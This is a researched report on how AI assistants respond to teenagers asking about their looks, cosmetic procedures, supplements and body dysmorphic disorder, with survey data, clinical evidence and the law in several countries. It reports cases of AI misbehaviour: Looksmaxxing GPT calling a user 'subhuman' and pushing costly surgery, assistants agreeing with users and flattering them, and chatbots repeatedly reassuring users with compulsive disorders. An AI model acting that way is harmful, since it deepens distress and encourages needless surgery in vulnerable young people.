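# How AI assistants should respond to adolescents who ask about changing their looks or having cosmetic surgery

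## What do teenagers ask AI assistants about changing their looks?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose systems that answer questions in conversation. Teenagers use them mostly for schoolwork and fun, but some also ask how to clear up acne, whether their jaw is too weak, how to lose weight before the summer, or whether they should get a nose job. This report covers adolescents aged 13 to 17. Most popular assistants accept users from age 13.

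Teenagers might ask the same question about changing their looks for very different reasons. Some are just curious. Some have a physical complaint that surgery relieves, such as back pain from heavy breasts. Others have body dysmorphic disorder (BDD), which surgery does not treat. People with BDD have a disabling preoccupation with flaws in their appearance that others see as slight or do not see at all.

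### From haircuts to surgery

A bad answer does more damage for some requests than for others. The risk is low for questions about hair, clothes, make-up and basic skin care, where a poor suggestion wastes a little money or leaves a teenager with a bad haircut for a few weeks. Emily Hemendinger, a clinical social worker at the University of Colorado who specialises in eating disorders and body image, says in *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026) that changing one's hair, make-up or clothing can be a healthy form of self-expression.

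Some teenagers ask an assistant to score or rank their looks, often from an uploaded photo. A low score can confirm what an anxious teenager already believes about their looks, and any score can lead them to ask how to raise it. These risks are easy to underrate because a rating doesn't change the body.

When teenagers ask about weight and muscle, the answers can affect bodies that are still growing. Most good advice is basic, such as regular meals, sleep and sensible training. But teenagers who are developing an eating disorder ask the same questions, and competent weight-loss advice can help them lose weight they need.

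Supplements and drugs range from protein powder to hormones and peptides. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that sellers market to teenagers for muscle growth and tanning. Hemendinger says there is limited evidence that these peptides are safe or effective, and that their risks, including hormonal disruption and contamination, are well documented.

Teenagers also ask about cosmetic procedures, meaning surgery or injections done to change looks rather than to restore function or repair a deformity. The common injections are Botox, which relaxes muscles to smooth lines, and fillers, which are gels that add volume to lips or cheeks. The effects of these injections mostly fade, but surgery on a nose, jaw or breasts is permanent.

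How distressed a teenager is may not match where their request falls in this ordering. A 16-year-old may ask about breast reduction after years of pain and a long talk with a doctor, while a teenager who asks about concealer may have stopped leaving the house.

### How many teenagers ask

Nobody appears to have measured how many teenagers ask AI assistants about their looks. There is good data on how many teenagers use assistants at all, and rougher data on related subjects such as diet.

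American surveys roughly agree on how many teenagers use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds used them in autumn 2025. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children in March 2026, found that 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds did, and ChatGPT was by far the most common choice as their main AI. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 90% of about 5,500 students having used one. This is not a national estimate, because the students came from 21 schools and districts that had already enrolled with the charity running the study, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

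Some users are younger than the rules allow. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, including more than a third of 9-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

The closest figures on how many teenagers ask AI about their bodies come from Common Sense Media's March survey. Among children who use AI, 60% of those aged 13 to 15 and 75% of those aged 16 and 17 had used it for information or advice about "your health or body". Including children who don't use AI, that is a little over half of the younger group and about two-thirds of the older one. But the survey counted the automatic summaries at the top of search results as AI, and many children read those without ever opening an assistant. "Health or body" also covers injuries such as a sprained ankle, as well as looks.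 Most of this use was occasional, with fewer than one in five AI users aged 9 to 17 seeking such advice every week.

Researchers at the University of Chicago surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in May 2026 for NORC's *Spotlight on Health* (2026). They asked what the teenagers had asked AI tools, and what social media had led them to change, over the previous three months.

| Subject | Asked an AI tool about it | Social media influenced a decision to change it |
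|---|---|---|
| Diet or nutrition | 45% | 35% |
| Exercise | 46% | 48% |
| Vitamins, supplements, performance products | 37% | 26% |
| Prescription medications or injections | 26% | 14% |

The last row covers anything a doctor prescribes, including acne tablets and asthma inhalers, so it doesn't show that a quarter of teenagers ask about Botox. Still, when NORC asked about the influence of social media, it gave weight-loss medications and hormones as examples, and one teenager in seven reported such an influence.

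A third survey, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), came closer to the subject of appearance. Google sponsored the study, which covered teenagers who had already used a chatbot. In the United States, 28% of them often sought advice on physical health (35% of boys and 21% of girls). Boys in that sample used chatbots more for almost everything, so the gap is poor evidence that they worry more about their bodies. The questionnaire, which the Digital Wellness Lab published separately, has an item on using AI for ideas about personal style, with make-up as an example, but none on asking whether one is good-looking.

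Questions about looks are probably not rare, since many teenagers ask about diet, exercise and supplements. Any percentage would be a guess.

When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would turn to first about their health or body, 73% chose a trusted adult and 12% chose an AI chatbot. Among children who use AI every day, 27% chose the chatbot.

### Looksmaxxing and the harsh verdict

Looksmaxxing is an online culture of maximising one's attractiveness. It grew out of "incel" forums, where men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate blame their romantic failures on women's preference for looks and money, and has since spread to TikTok and Instagram. Followers distinguish "softmaxxing" (skin care, haircuts, diet, fitness) from "hardmaxxing", which includes surgery, drugs such as growth hormones and, in some communities, deliberate injury to the face, which is dangerous and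 has no evidence behind it. Hemendinger told Behounek that looksmaxxing has also become a competition among boys and men, who post pictures of their faces for strangers to analyse and ridicule. Girls and women face the same pressure in other forms. Hemendinger's female patients talk about influencers who promote peptides for skin, muscle and tanning.

People now upload a picture and ask the AI to "rate me really harshly", Hemendinger says. The wording makes sense if the user suspects that assistants flatter people. But it also makes the rating unreliable, because an assistant that follows instructions will list faults in any face when asked. The rating also isn't based on any agreed scale.

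Teenagers may trust a chatbot's score for their looks more than they should. At least two-thirds of the teenagers Bickham and colleagues surveyed described the chatbot they used as logical, accurate or warm, and only 35% of the children in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Teenagers can also ask a chatbot for another opinion at any hour. One 15-year-old told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he "kept asking ChatGPT" whether he would be OK. Teenagers who worry about their faces can do the same. Clinicians call this reassurance seeking, and it brings brief relief but keeps the worry going. A higher score may therefore not help, and Hemendinger advises parents against answering a child's strong negative beliefs with "you look beautiful".

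The best-documented chatbot built to give verdicts on people's looks is Looksmaxxing GPT, which OpenAI has since removed. It was one of the "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users customise with their own instructions and data and can share through OpenAI's store. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, found it ranked sixth in the store's "Lifestyle" section. By then it had held more than 700,000 conversations, according to Business Insider figures cited in VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You'll Regret It*.

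White's *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to "subhuman" men* describes a chatbot that scored users' photographs out of ten on the "PSL" scale, named after three early incel and "manosphere" forums. It gave one man's headshot a score of 2.5 to 3.0 and the label "subhuman". The chatbot then generated a plan of at least eight procedures, including jaw implants, nose surgery, hair transplants and hormone therapy. It estimated that the facial surgery would cost $50,000 to $200,000 and promised a score of up to 7.5 afterwards. When the user asked what to do if he did not want surgery, the chatbot replied that he could not compete without it.

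Another man in White's account scored about 7, close to what the first man was supposed to reach by having his face rebuilt, but he too got recommendations for jaw implants and eye surgery. It is unclear what score, if any, would end the recommendations. The scores were also unreliable. VICE notes that a Business Insider reporter got a 5 for a photo without make-up and moved up a category with lipstick and better light.

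Under its published policy, OpenAI reviewed GPTs against its usage rules and put those in the store through further automated and human checks. White writes that OpenAI first declined to act on reports about this GPT, then took it down. The case shows that a chatbot that ranked faces and recommended surgery passed whatever review OpenAI applied and attracted a large audience. It doesn't prove harm to teenagers, because neither account gives the users' ages and the faces in White's examples are men's.

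### How a company sets an assistant's behaviour

Looksmaxxing GPT ran on the same technology as ordinary ChatGPT, which is possible because a company can shape an assistant's behaviour in more than one way. The first is training, in which the developer fits a model to an enormous body of text, then trains it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This gives the model lasting tendencies, such as caution about medical questions. The second is written instructions, which the model receives along with the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company or an outside developer can rewrite these without retraining the model, and Looksmaxxing GPT's creator worked at this level. The third is classifiers, separate programs that label messages, images or accounts and can block a reply or move a user onto stricter settings. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August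 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Testers describe it in Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features". It is not a new model, and OpenAI turns these features on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

### A sound answer for the wrong person

Ordinary ChatGPT raises a harder problem than Looksmaxxing GPT, whose advice was bad for everyone. In TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox*, the journalist Becca Caddy describes how the standard version answered questions a teenager might ask. She tested it in the week that ChatGPT for Teens came out, using a free account on which she had given her age as 18. OpenAI did not ask her to prove her age.

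The Botox answer covered the advantages and drawbacks in a clinical tone and ended by suggesting that a conservative first treatment could preserve some natural movement in the forehead. Caddy accepted this as advice to an adult but objected to its premise that the decision belonged to the user and the assistant's role was to help her make it well. A 13-year-old cannot normally make that decision alone and has few lines for the drug to smooth. She may be asking because of a video or a remark at school. An answer that moves on to the style of the first treatment skips the question of why she wants Botox at all.

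ChatGPT responded similarly when Caddy asked how to lose weight as quickly as possible. It warned against crash dieting, suggested a moderate approach, and then asked for her height, weight and activity level to tailor its advice. Those follow-up questions are good practice with an adult, but Caddy thought a hard stop might be better with a younger teenager.

This test involved one journalist using one account, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. She could not compare the teenage version because OpenAI had not yet released it in her region. She also recognized that a 17-year-old may feel talked down to by an answer that suits a 13-year-old.

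### Four ways to respond

An assistant can respond to these requests in four basic ways, two of which are informing and refusing. Informing means answering the question accurately and leaving the decision to the user and those who must consent. If a 14-year-old asks about Botox, the assistant would explain what the drug does, what can go wrong, and who has to agree before a clinic will inject it. Refusing means declining to give some or all of what the user asked for. For example, an assistant may decline to score a face but still discuss skin care.

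Harm reduction means making a risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring the person to give it up. For example, an assistant might tell a boy who is set on taking a supplement which symptoms mean he should see a doctor. Caddy at TechRadar noticed that ChatGPT often takes this approach by default, accepting the user's goal and suggesting a safer way to reach it. She doubted that this is always enough for a child. Referral means directing the user to someone else, such as a parent, a clinician or a helpline.

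Real replies mix these approaches. ChatGPT's weight-loss answer informed and reduced harm in the same few sentences. A refusal may come with a referral, or it may end the conversation, leaving the teenager free to try another chatbot.

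## When is the wish to look different a sign of a disorder?

Wanting to look different is usually not a sign of a disorder. Most people worry about their appearance at some point, as Hemendinger says in *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?* (Hastings, 2025). A disorder is more likely when the worry takes up hours of the day, makes a teenager repeatedly check or hide a feature, and keeps them away from school or friends.

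### What counts as body dysmorphic disorder

Psychiatrists diagnose BDD using the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Psychiatric News' *Body Dysmorphic Disorder Said to Be Significantly Impairing in Adolescence* lists the criteria, all of which a person has to meet:

- They are preoccupied with one or more flaws in their appearance that other people cannot see or consider slight.
- They respond with repetitive behaviour, such as checking mirrors, grooming excessively, picking their skin, asking for reassurance or comparing themselves with others.
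- The preoccupation causes them serious distress or interferes with school, friendships or another important part of life.
- An eating disorder does not explain the preoccupation better.

The first criterion depends on what other people see. A teenager who is unhappy about a cleft palate does not have BDD for that reason alone, because anyone can see it. An assistant that reads only "my nose is huge" can't tell how the nose looks to other people.

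Clinicians also grade insight, which is how far a person recognises that their belief about their looks may be wrong. Cleveland Clinic's *Body Dysmorphic Disorder* describes a range from people who accept that they may be mistaken to people who are completely sure the flaw is real. A teenager who is completely sure is unlikely to ask an assistant whether they have BDD and more likely to ask who can fix their nose.

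Muscle dysmorphia is a form of BDD in which a person believes their body is too small or not muscular enough. According to Cleveland Clinic, it can lead to frequent exercise, strict dieting and supplement or steroid use. A boy with muscle dysmorphia may therefore ask an assistant the same questions as a boy without it who has just joined a gym.

Eating disorders such as anorexia and bulimia centre on weight, body shape and food. People with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) more often fix on a particular feature, such as their skin, nose or hair. But the stomach is also a common worry in BDD, so the feature doesn't always settle the diagnosis. DSM-5 attributes a preoccupation with fat or weight to an eating disorder if the person has one. If the same person is also severely distressed by the shape of their nose, they can have both disorders. *Clinical characteristics of 172 children and adolescents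 with body dysmorphic disorder* (Rautio, Jassi and colleagues, 2020) found that 18 of the 172 patients had both.

The behaviour overlaps even more. People with either muscle dysmorphia or an eating disorder may check their bodies, wear baggy clothes to hide them and ask for reassurance, according to *Epidemiology of eating disorders, eating disordered behaviour, and body image disturbance*, a 2015 review of research on males. But checking does not prove that someone has a disorder. In an American survey cited in the review, about 9% of men aged 18 to 35 reported frequent body checking.

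### How many adolescents have BDD

The best figures come from a 2017 national survey of young people's mental health in England. Krebs, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology of Body Dysmorphic Disorder and Appearance Preoccupation in Youth*, analysed its data on 7,654 people aged 5 to 19. They found BDD in 1.9% of adolescents (ages 12 to 19) and 0.1% of younger children. Across all ages surveyed, BDD was much more common in girls (1.8%) than in boys (0.3%), whereas Hemendinger told Hastings that it is almost as common in men as in women.

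Estimates vary, partly because researchers use different questionnaires and definitions, and partly because they study people in different settings. A German study found BDD in 3.6% of 15- to 21-year-olds, according to Schmidt, Schoenenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of an internet-based, therapist-guided cognitive behavioral therapy intervention for adolescents*. *Prevalence of Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, a 2025 meta-analysis, cites rates of 2.9% to 20% in cosmetic and dermatology clinics.

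BDD is probably more common among adolescents who ask an assistant about their looks than among those in a school, but less common than among those in a clinic. If about one adolescent in fifty has BDD, most of those who ask about their looks don't have it. But people with BDD ask for reassurance as part of the disorder, so they probably send far more than a fiftieth of the messages about noses and skin, though nobody has measured this.

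Many more teenagers fall just short of a diagnosis. Krebs and colleagues found that preoccupation with appearance was more common than full BDD and came with similar impairment and additional disorders. Schneider (2017), in *Subthreshold body dysmorphic disorder in adolescents*, also found substantial difficulties in adolescents just below the threshold for diagnosis. An assistant that took care only with diagnosed teenagers would miss most of those who are struggling.

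### Onset, impairment and suicide risk

BDD usually starts in adolescence. Rautio and colleagues studied 172 patients at specialist clinics in Stockholm and London. The patients were 15.6 years old on average when they were assessed, and they dated their first symptoms to an average age of 12.6. Earlier studies put the average onset at about 16. The clinic figure is bound to be lower, because clinics for young people don't treat anyone whose BDD starts at 25. Still, it means that some children are already ill when they reach the minimum age for most assistants.

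Only 31% of these patients attended school full time, and 32% had stopped going altogether. Just over half had poor insight or none, and only one of the 166 had excellent insight. They were at the severe end of the disorder, though, since the London clinic in particular takes complex cases that ordinary services have already tried to treat.

The link with self-harm also appears outside clinics. In the English survey, 46% of young people with BDD had harmed themselves or attempted suicide at some time, compared with 8% of those without BDD. The 46% figure is based on only about 80 people. Katharine Phillips, a psychiatrist who specialises in BDD, told Psychiatric News that combining self-harm and suicide attempts was another weakness of the survey.

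Studies that count suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts separately disagree about how common attempts are. Among the Stockholm and London patients, 59% had had suicidal thoughts and 11% had attempted suicide. In an older study by Phillips of 36 adolescents with BDD, 81% had had suicidal thoughts and 44% had attempted suicide. An estimate from only 36 patients can be far off, but even the lower rate of attempts is about one patient in nine. None of these studies shows that BDD alone causes the suicidal thoughts or attempts. About 70% of the young people with BDD in the English survey had another psychiatric disorder, most often anxiety or depression, and depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

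### The cycle of checking and relief

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the main psychological treatment for BDD, is based on an explanation of why the worry persists. For example, a 15-year-old girl believes her nose is crooked. She studies it in the mirror, and the longer she looks, the worse it seems. She feels anxious and ashamed, and to relieve the feeling she takes another photo or asks her mother whether her nose looks all right. Her mother says it does, and the girl feels better for a while.

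But because she asked, she never found out that the anxiety would have faded without an answer, or that she could have gone to school without anyone mentioning her nose. When the doubt returns, she knows no other way to relieve it, so over time she asks more often and worries more.

Researchers have tested parts of this account, mostly in adults and often in people who do not have BDD. The evidence on attention is fairly direct. *Selective Visual Attention during Mirror Exposure in Anorexia and Bulimia Nervosa* reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they looked in a mirror. Patients with anorexia or bulimia looked longest at the body part they liked least, while healthy participants showed no such preference. Each group had only 16 people.

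Staring at a facial feature may also change how attractive a face looks. In *Gazing at facial features increases dissociation and decreases attractiveness ratings*, Möllmann, Hunger and colleagues (2019) asked 65 women without BDD to gaze at the nose in a photograph of a face. Afterwards the women felt more detached from their surroundings and rated faces as less attractive. If this happens in a laboratory, a girl who examines her own nose every evening could plausibly convince herself that it is flawed.

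Distress seems to lead to checking. *Mental Imagery of the Self in Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, a 2026 review, found that when people have upsetting mental pictures of themselves, those with BDD check mirrors or hide the feature that upsets them more consistently than others do. It is less certain that checking brings relief. *Does Body Checking Regulate Emotions?* (Hofschröer, Vivell and colleagues, 2026) reports that negative feelings fall after body checking in some studies but not in others.

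The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which relief now leads to stronger worry later. It comes mainly from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a related condition in which people perform rituals to quiet intrusive thoughts. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) reports that when relatives keep answering questions from a person with OCD, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. For body dysmorphic disorder (BDD), Möllmann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had tested the link between rituals and preoccupation.

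Between 92% and 100% of parents of adolescents with BDD accommodate the disorder in ways such as reassuring their child, buying beauty products or changing family routines, according to Lavell, Oar and Rapee (2026) in *Developmentally Tailored Telehealth-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adolescents with Body Dysmorphic Disorder*. Most clinicians who treat BDD assume that accommodation keeps it going, which is reasonable given what happens in OCD. These figures don't prove it, though, because parents may do more for a child who is more distressed.

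### When the reassurance comes from an assistant

A mother whose daughter asks the same question ten times in an evening eventually gets tired of it, and the daughter may not believe her answer anyway. Hemendinger says that patients discount a parent's compliment because it comes from a parent. A chatbot can seem more objective. Toni Pikoos, a clinical psychologist in Melbourne, says in the BDD Foundation's *How is AI impacting those with BDD?* that users trust a chatbot's verdict over a person's because it "doesn't have anything to gain".

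Zaboski and colleagues, psychiatric researchers at Yale, explain why an assistant might reinforce the cycle more efficiently than a relative. It answers within seconds, in a confident tone, and addresses the user's exact fear. It costs almost nothing to use, and the user can ask again as soon as the doubt returns. A user with BDD can also upload photographs, ask for a comparison with an ideal face, and rephrase the question until the answer feels right.

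Assistants also tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings that favour agreeable answers. If a boy asks how to correct his weak jaw, an assistant may list treatments without questioning whether his jaw is weak.

In BDD, reassurance can be as harmful as criticism. Hemendinger says that patients who upload a picture and hear that they look fine need to ask more and more often to get the same relief. If ChatGPT instead agrees that their teeth are yellow and crooked and tells them what to fix, their depression can deepen. Even an accurate and kind assessment may therefore do harm if the patient has already asked for many that day.

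So far, this is mostly clinicians' inference. Zaboski and colleagues offer their account as hypotheses and write that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that treatment depends on. They also expect the account to fit OCD better than body dysmorphic disorder (BDD).

Pikoos says of AI that "it's almost coming up in every single session" with clients who have BDD, many of whom ask it to judge their attractiveness or suggest cosmetic improvements. Kitty Newman, who runs a charity called the BDD Foundation, thinks shame makes it easier for them to talk to a machine than to a person. But patients who see a specialist are not typical, and neither Pikoos nor Newman says how many are teenagers. On AI use more broadly, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British poll of 197 practitioners in which seven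 in ten were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support.

The closest we have to first-hand evidence concerns OCD. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with the disorder, and 31 of them described using AI for compulsions such as seeking reassurance or confessing. Several people had turned to a chatbot to spare their family or friends. One thought their friends now believed the problem had improved, because they had stopped asking those friends questions. Another said a web search also gives reassurance but cannot get into the specifics the way ChatGPT does.

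Some people in the forum had better experiences. One person said that AI reassurance always helped to end a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had detected the pattern and stopped answering. Barkhuff coded the posts alone, did not sample them at random, and left out posts whose writers said they were under 18. The posts show that people with OCD use chatbots for reassurance and that many of them regret it, but they can't show whether the chatbots made anyone's disorder worse.

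One study suggests that heavy AI use is sometimes a symptom of distress and not its source. The study, described in the 2026 review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. The study didn't look at BDD or questions about appearance, so it doesn't refute the clinicians.

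Some chatbots may help. JEM is a chatbot that follows fixed rules and takes users through short exercises on body image. Sharp and Hu (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, asked users to rate their mood and body satisfaction immediately before and after an exercise, and found differences that ranged from very small to large. The study had no control group, and its respondents were self-selected and mostly young adults. JEM gives users exercises rather than judgments of their appearance, so using it is very different from asking an assistant to score a selfie.

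Zaboski and colleagues suggest telling ordinary use from reassurance seeking by looking at when the person stops. Someone who wants a skin-care routine stops once they have one, while someone seeking reassurance stops when they feel certain, and that feeling does not last. The idea is untested, but it fits the criteria on repetition, and it suggests that asking about a nose many times reveals much more than asking once.

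### What treatment achieves

CBT for BDD tries to break the cycle. Its core is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient faces a feared situation, such as going to school without make-up, and does not check, hide or ask for reassurance. The table covers the main studies in adolescents, including a small trial of online treatment, *Therapist-guided, Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for adolescents with body dysmorphic disorder*. Researchers usually say a patient has responded if their score on a standard severity scale falls by at least 30%.

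| Treatment | Participants | Comparison | Responded by the end of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face CBT, first randomised trial | 30, aged 12–18 | Written information and weekly phone calls | 40% v 7% |
| Face-to-face CBT, often with medication, at the Stockholm and London clinics | 96 or 140 (later papers differ), aged 10–18 | None | 79% |
| CBT by video call (Lavell and colleagues) | 16, aged 12–16 | Each patient's own symptoms before treatment | 67% of the 9 treated, 38% of all 16 |
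| Online CBT with a therapist's written support, feasibility trial | 20, aged 12–17 | None | 74%, three months after treatment |
| Online CBT with a therapist's written support (Schmidt and colleagues) | 45, aged 16–21 | Supportive messages from the same therapist | 67% v 27% of those assessed |

The results are encouraging but come from small studies, and a patient whose score falls by 30% can still be ill. Lavell and colleagues report that a year after the first randomised trial, half of the adolescents who had received CBT counted as responders, but most still had symptoms, two had attempted suicide and 27% still wanted cosmetic surgery. In their own study, seven of the 16 patients dropped out early.

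The trial by Schmidt and colleagues appears to have the strongest result, with 62% of the CBT patients assessed at the end in remission and none of the comparison group. However, only 13 of the 29 people in the CBT group finished the programme, so that is about eight of the 29. The researchers also stopped randomising partway through and put the last 17 recruits straight into CBT. The participants' median age was 20, so most were not adolescents as this report defines them.

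It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from facing feared situations without checking. In *Efficacy and cost-effectiveness of Internet-delivered cognitive-behavior therapy for children and adolescents*, Fernández de la Cruz, Birovecz and colleagues (2026) cite an American study of 50 adults with BDD in which relaxation exercises worked as well as a computer programme that trained people to interpret situations less negatively. They are comparing online CBT with online relaxation training in 154 Swedish adolescents aged 12 to 17, and were still recruiting in August 2026. If CBT works better, that will be the best evidence so far that facing feared situations without checking matters in this age group.

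Doctors also prescribe SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, alone or alongside CBT. Phillips told Psychiatric News that either treatment can be highly effective in adolescents. The evidence for both treatments comes mostly from adults.

Lavell and colleagues report that less than half of adolescents with BDD receive psychotherapy for their appearance concerns. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) note that few clinicians are trained to provide exposure treatment for it. Cleveland Clinic advises against surgery for BDD, but of the Stockholm and London patients who answered the question, 54% wanted a cosmetic procedure and about one in ten had already had one.

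## Who may have cosmetic surgery before 18, and how do they fare?

People under 18 can legally have cosmetic surgery in Britain, Australia and the United States, though the conditions differ. England has already banned cosmetic Botox and fillers for this age group, and the government wants to ban most cosmetic surgery for them there too. How well patients do depends heavily on why they want the procedure. Teenagers with a physical complaint, such as pain from heavy breasts, mostly report large benefits, although the studies are weak. People with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) rarely recover from it after a cosmetic procedure.

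### Who has to agree

Before operating on a child, a surgeon needs consent from someone with the legal power to give it, usually a parent. Doctors also look for the child's assent, meaning that the child agrees to the operation even though they cannot legally authorise it. Assent matters especially in cosmetic surgery because a child who refuses an operation that a parent wants comes to no medical harm.

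Many legal systems also let a sufficiently mature minor consent without a parent. In England this rule comes from *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority*, a 1985 case about contraceptive advice for girls under 16. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if they have enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves. Australian courts apply the same test, so practitioners there can still use their own judgement about under-18s who want cosmetic procedures, according to The Independent.

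The test applies to one decision at a time. A 15-year-old might understand mole removal well enough to consent to it, but not a nose operation that could affect their breathing and may need repeating.

A minor who is mature enough to consent to an operation still can't require a surgeon to perform it. In *Communication, partnership and teamwork*, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them to provide cosmetic procedures to under-18s only when this is in the young person's best interests. Even if the young person has the capacity to decide, the doctor should encourage them to involve their parents. A parent can consent for a child who lacks that capacity, but the doctor must not go ahead if the child does not want the procedure.

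American law gives parents more control. *Cosmetic Surgery in Teens*, a guide for parents on the American Academy of Pediatrics' website, says that no specific US law stops teenagers from having cosmetic surgery, but that patients under 18 need a parent's consent. Some states let mature minors consent to some treatments themselves, but a teenager is unlikely to get a nose job that way.

The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Plastic Surgery for Teenagers* advises that, as well as having a parent's consent, the teenager should be the one who asks for surgery and should keep asking over time. They should have realistic expectations and be mature enough to cope with pain and temporary disfigurement. The society advises against surgery for teenagers who are prone to mood swings, misuse drugs or alcohol, or are in treatment for depression or another mental illness. Applied strictly, this would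 rule out a girl whose depression comes partly from years of back pain, so her surgeon would have to weigh that advice against the society's recommendation to evaluate each case carefully.

### What the rules allow in late 2026

| Place | Botox and fillers for looks, under 18 | Cosmetic surgery, under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| England | A criminal offence since October 2021 | Legal with valid consent; the government proposed a ban in October 2026 |
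| Scotland | Parliament passed a ban in 2026, which needs further regulations to take effect | Legal with valid consent |
| Wales | No age limit as of 2025 | Legal with valid consent |
| Australia | Regulators tell practitioners not to provide them | Allowed after an independent evaluation and a three-month wait |
| United States | No specific national ban; a parent must consent | No specific national ban; a parent must consent |

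England bans cosmetic Botox and filler injections for under-18s, even with a parent's permission. Booking the appointment is also an offence, according to *Botulinum toxin and cosmetic fillers for under 18s* (2021), the government's guidance for families. The GMC describes one exception, which allows a doctor, nurse, dentist or pharmacist to give the treatment if a doctor has approved it for an assessed medical need. If a 15-year-old in Leeds asks an assistant about Botox for her forehead, "talk to your parents first" is incomplete advice, because her parents can't make it legal.

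The *Botulinum Toxin and Cosmetic Fillers (Children) Act 2021* covers only injections given in England. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which had recommended that under-18s get cosmetic procedures only from a team of different health professionals, welcomed the Act but noted that clinics in Wales could still inject teenagers. That was still true in 2025, when the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Wales had introduced licences for some cosmetic procedures but not for Botox or fillers. A teenager in Bristol could find a legal provider a short train ride away in Cardiff.

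The *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Act 2026* (2026) prohibits a range of non-surgical procedures for under-18s in Scotland. It became law on 12 May 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers make regulations, and they cannot bring some sections into force before 6 September 2027.

England's proposed ban on cosmetic surgery for under-18s is not yet law. In October, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Cosmetic cowboys crackdown continues with new restrictions* (2026) announced that cosmetic surgery and other high-risk procedures were "banned for under-18s", but explained further down that these were draft rules, due to go to Parliament in spring 2027. A consultation on them runs until 13 January 2027. An assistant that relied on the headline would wrongly tell a 17-year-old that the ban was already in force.

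The proposal would still allow some operations on minors. Patient Safety Learning's *Restrictions on the performance of high-risk cosmetic and wellbeing procedures in England* (2026) describes exceptions for procedures that the National Health Service (NHS) provides or that a health professional performs to treat a medical condition. A breast reduction for back pain should therefore remain possible. The ban would also cover deep chemical peels, some laser treatments and fillers in parts of the body other than the face, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Restrictions on the performance of high-risk cosmetic and wellbeing procedures in England* (2026). Arranging such a procedure for someone under 18 would be an offence too.

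Australia relies mainly on waiting and assessment. Under the Medical Board of Australia's *Guidelines for registered medical practitioners who perform cosmetic surgery and procedures* (2023), every cosmetic surgery patient needs a referral from a doctor who does not do cosmetic work, at least two consultations, and a check for BDD. Patients under 18 must also see a psychologist, psychiatrist or general practitioner who works independently of the surgeon. They must then wait at least three months between giving consent and having the operation, and the surgeon should encourage them to discuss their reasons with their own doctor during that time. Adults have to wait only seven days before booking.

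In Australia, a surgeon must be satisfied that a patient under 18 has the capacity to consent, and should consider the parents' views where practicable. This is nearly the reverse of American practice. A 17-year-old in Sydney who has that capacity might have surgery that her parents oppose, and a 13-year-old who doesn't understand the operation shouldn't have it even if both parents want it.

Australia's waiting period for non-surgical procedures is seven days. The Medical Board's guidelines covered only doctors, but in September 2025 the national regulator, Ahpra, extended similar rules to nurses, dentists and other registered practitioners. Ahpra's *Putting patients first* (2025) also announced a ban on practitioners' advertising aimed at under-18s. These are professional standards, not criminal laws, so a practitioner who ignores them risks losing their registration.

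Nobody seems to have tested whether a cooling-off period improves teenagers' decisions. It might help someone who wants a new nose because of a remark at a party. It is less likely to help someone with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD), whose preoccupation can last for years and who would probably still want the operation after three months.

### How teenagers fare after common operations

American surgeons performed 23,527 cosmetic operations on people aged 19 and under in 2022, according to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons. Four types of operation made up about two-thirds of the total. The figures include 18- and 19-year-olds, who can consent for themselves.

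| Operation | US patients aged 19 and under, 2022 | When surgeons will usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast reduction | More than 5,900 | Once the breasts have stopped growing |
| Nose surgery | More than 4,800 | From about 15 or 16 in girls, a year later in boys |
| Male breast tissue removal | 2,900 | Depends on the cause and on whether the tissue is going away |
| Ear correction | More than 1,700 | Any time after age five |

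There were also about 244,000 minimally invasive procedures. Most appear to have been laser skin treatments, which numbered about 197,000, so the total does not show how many American teenagers get Botox or fillers.

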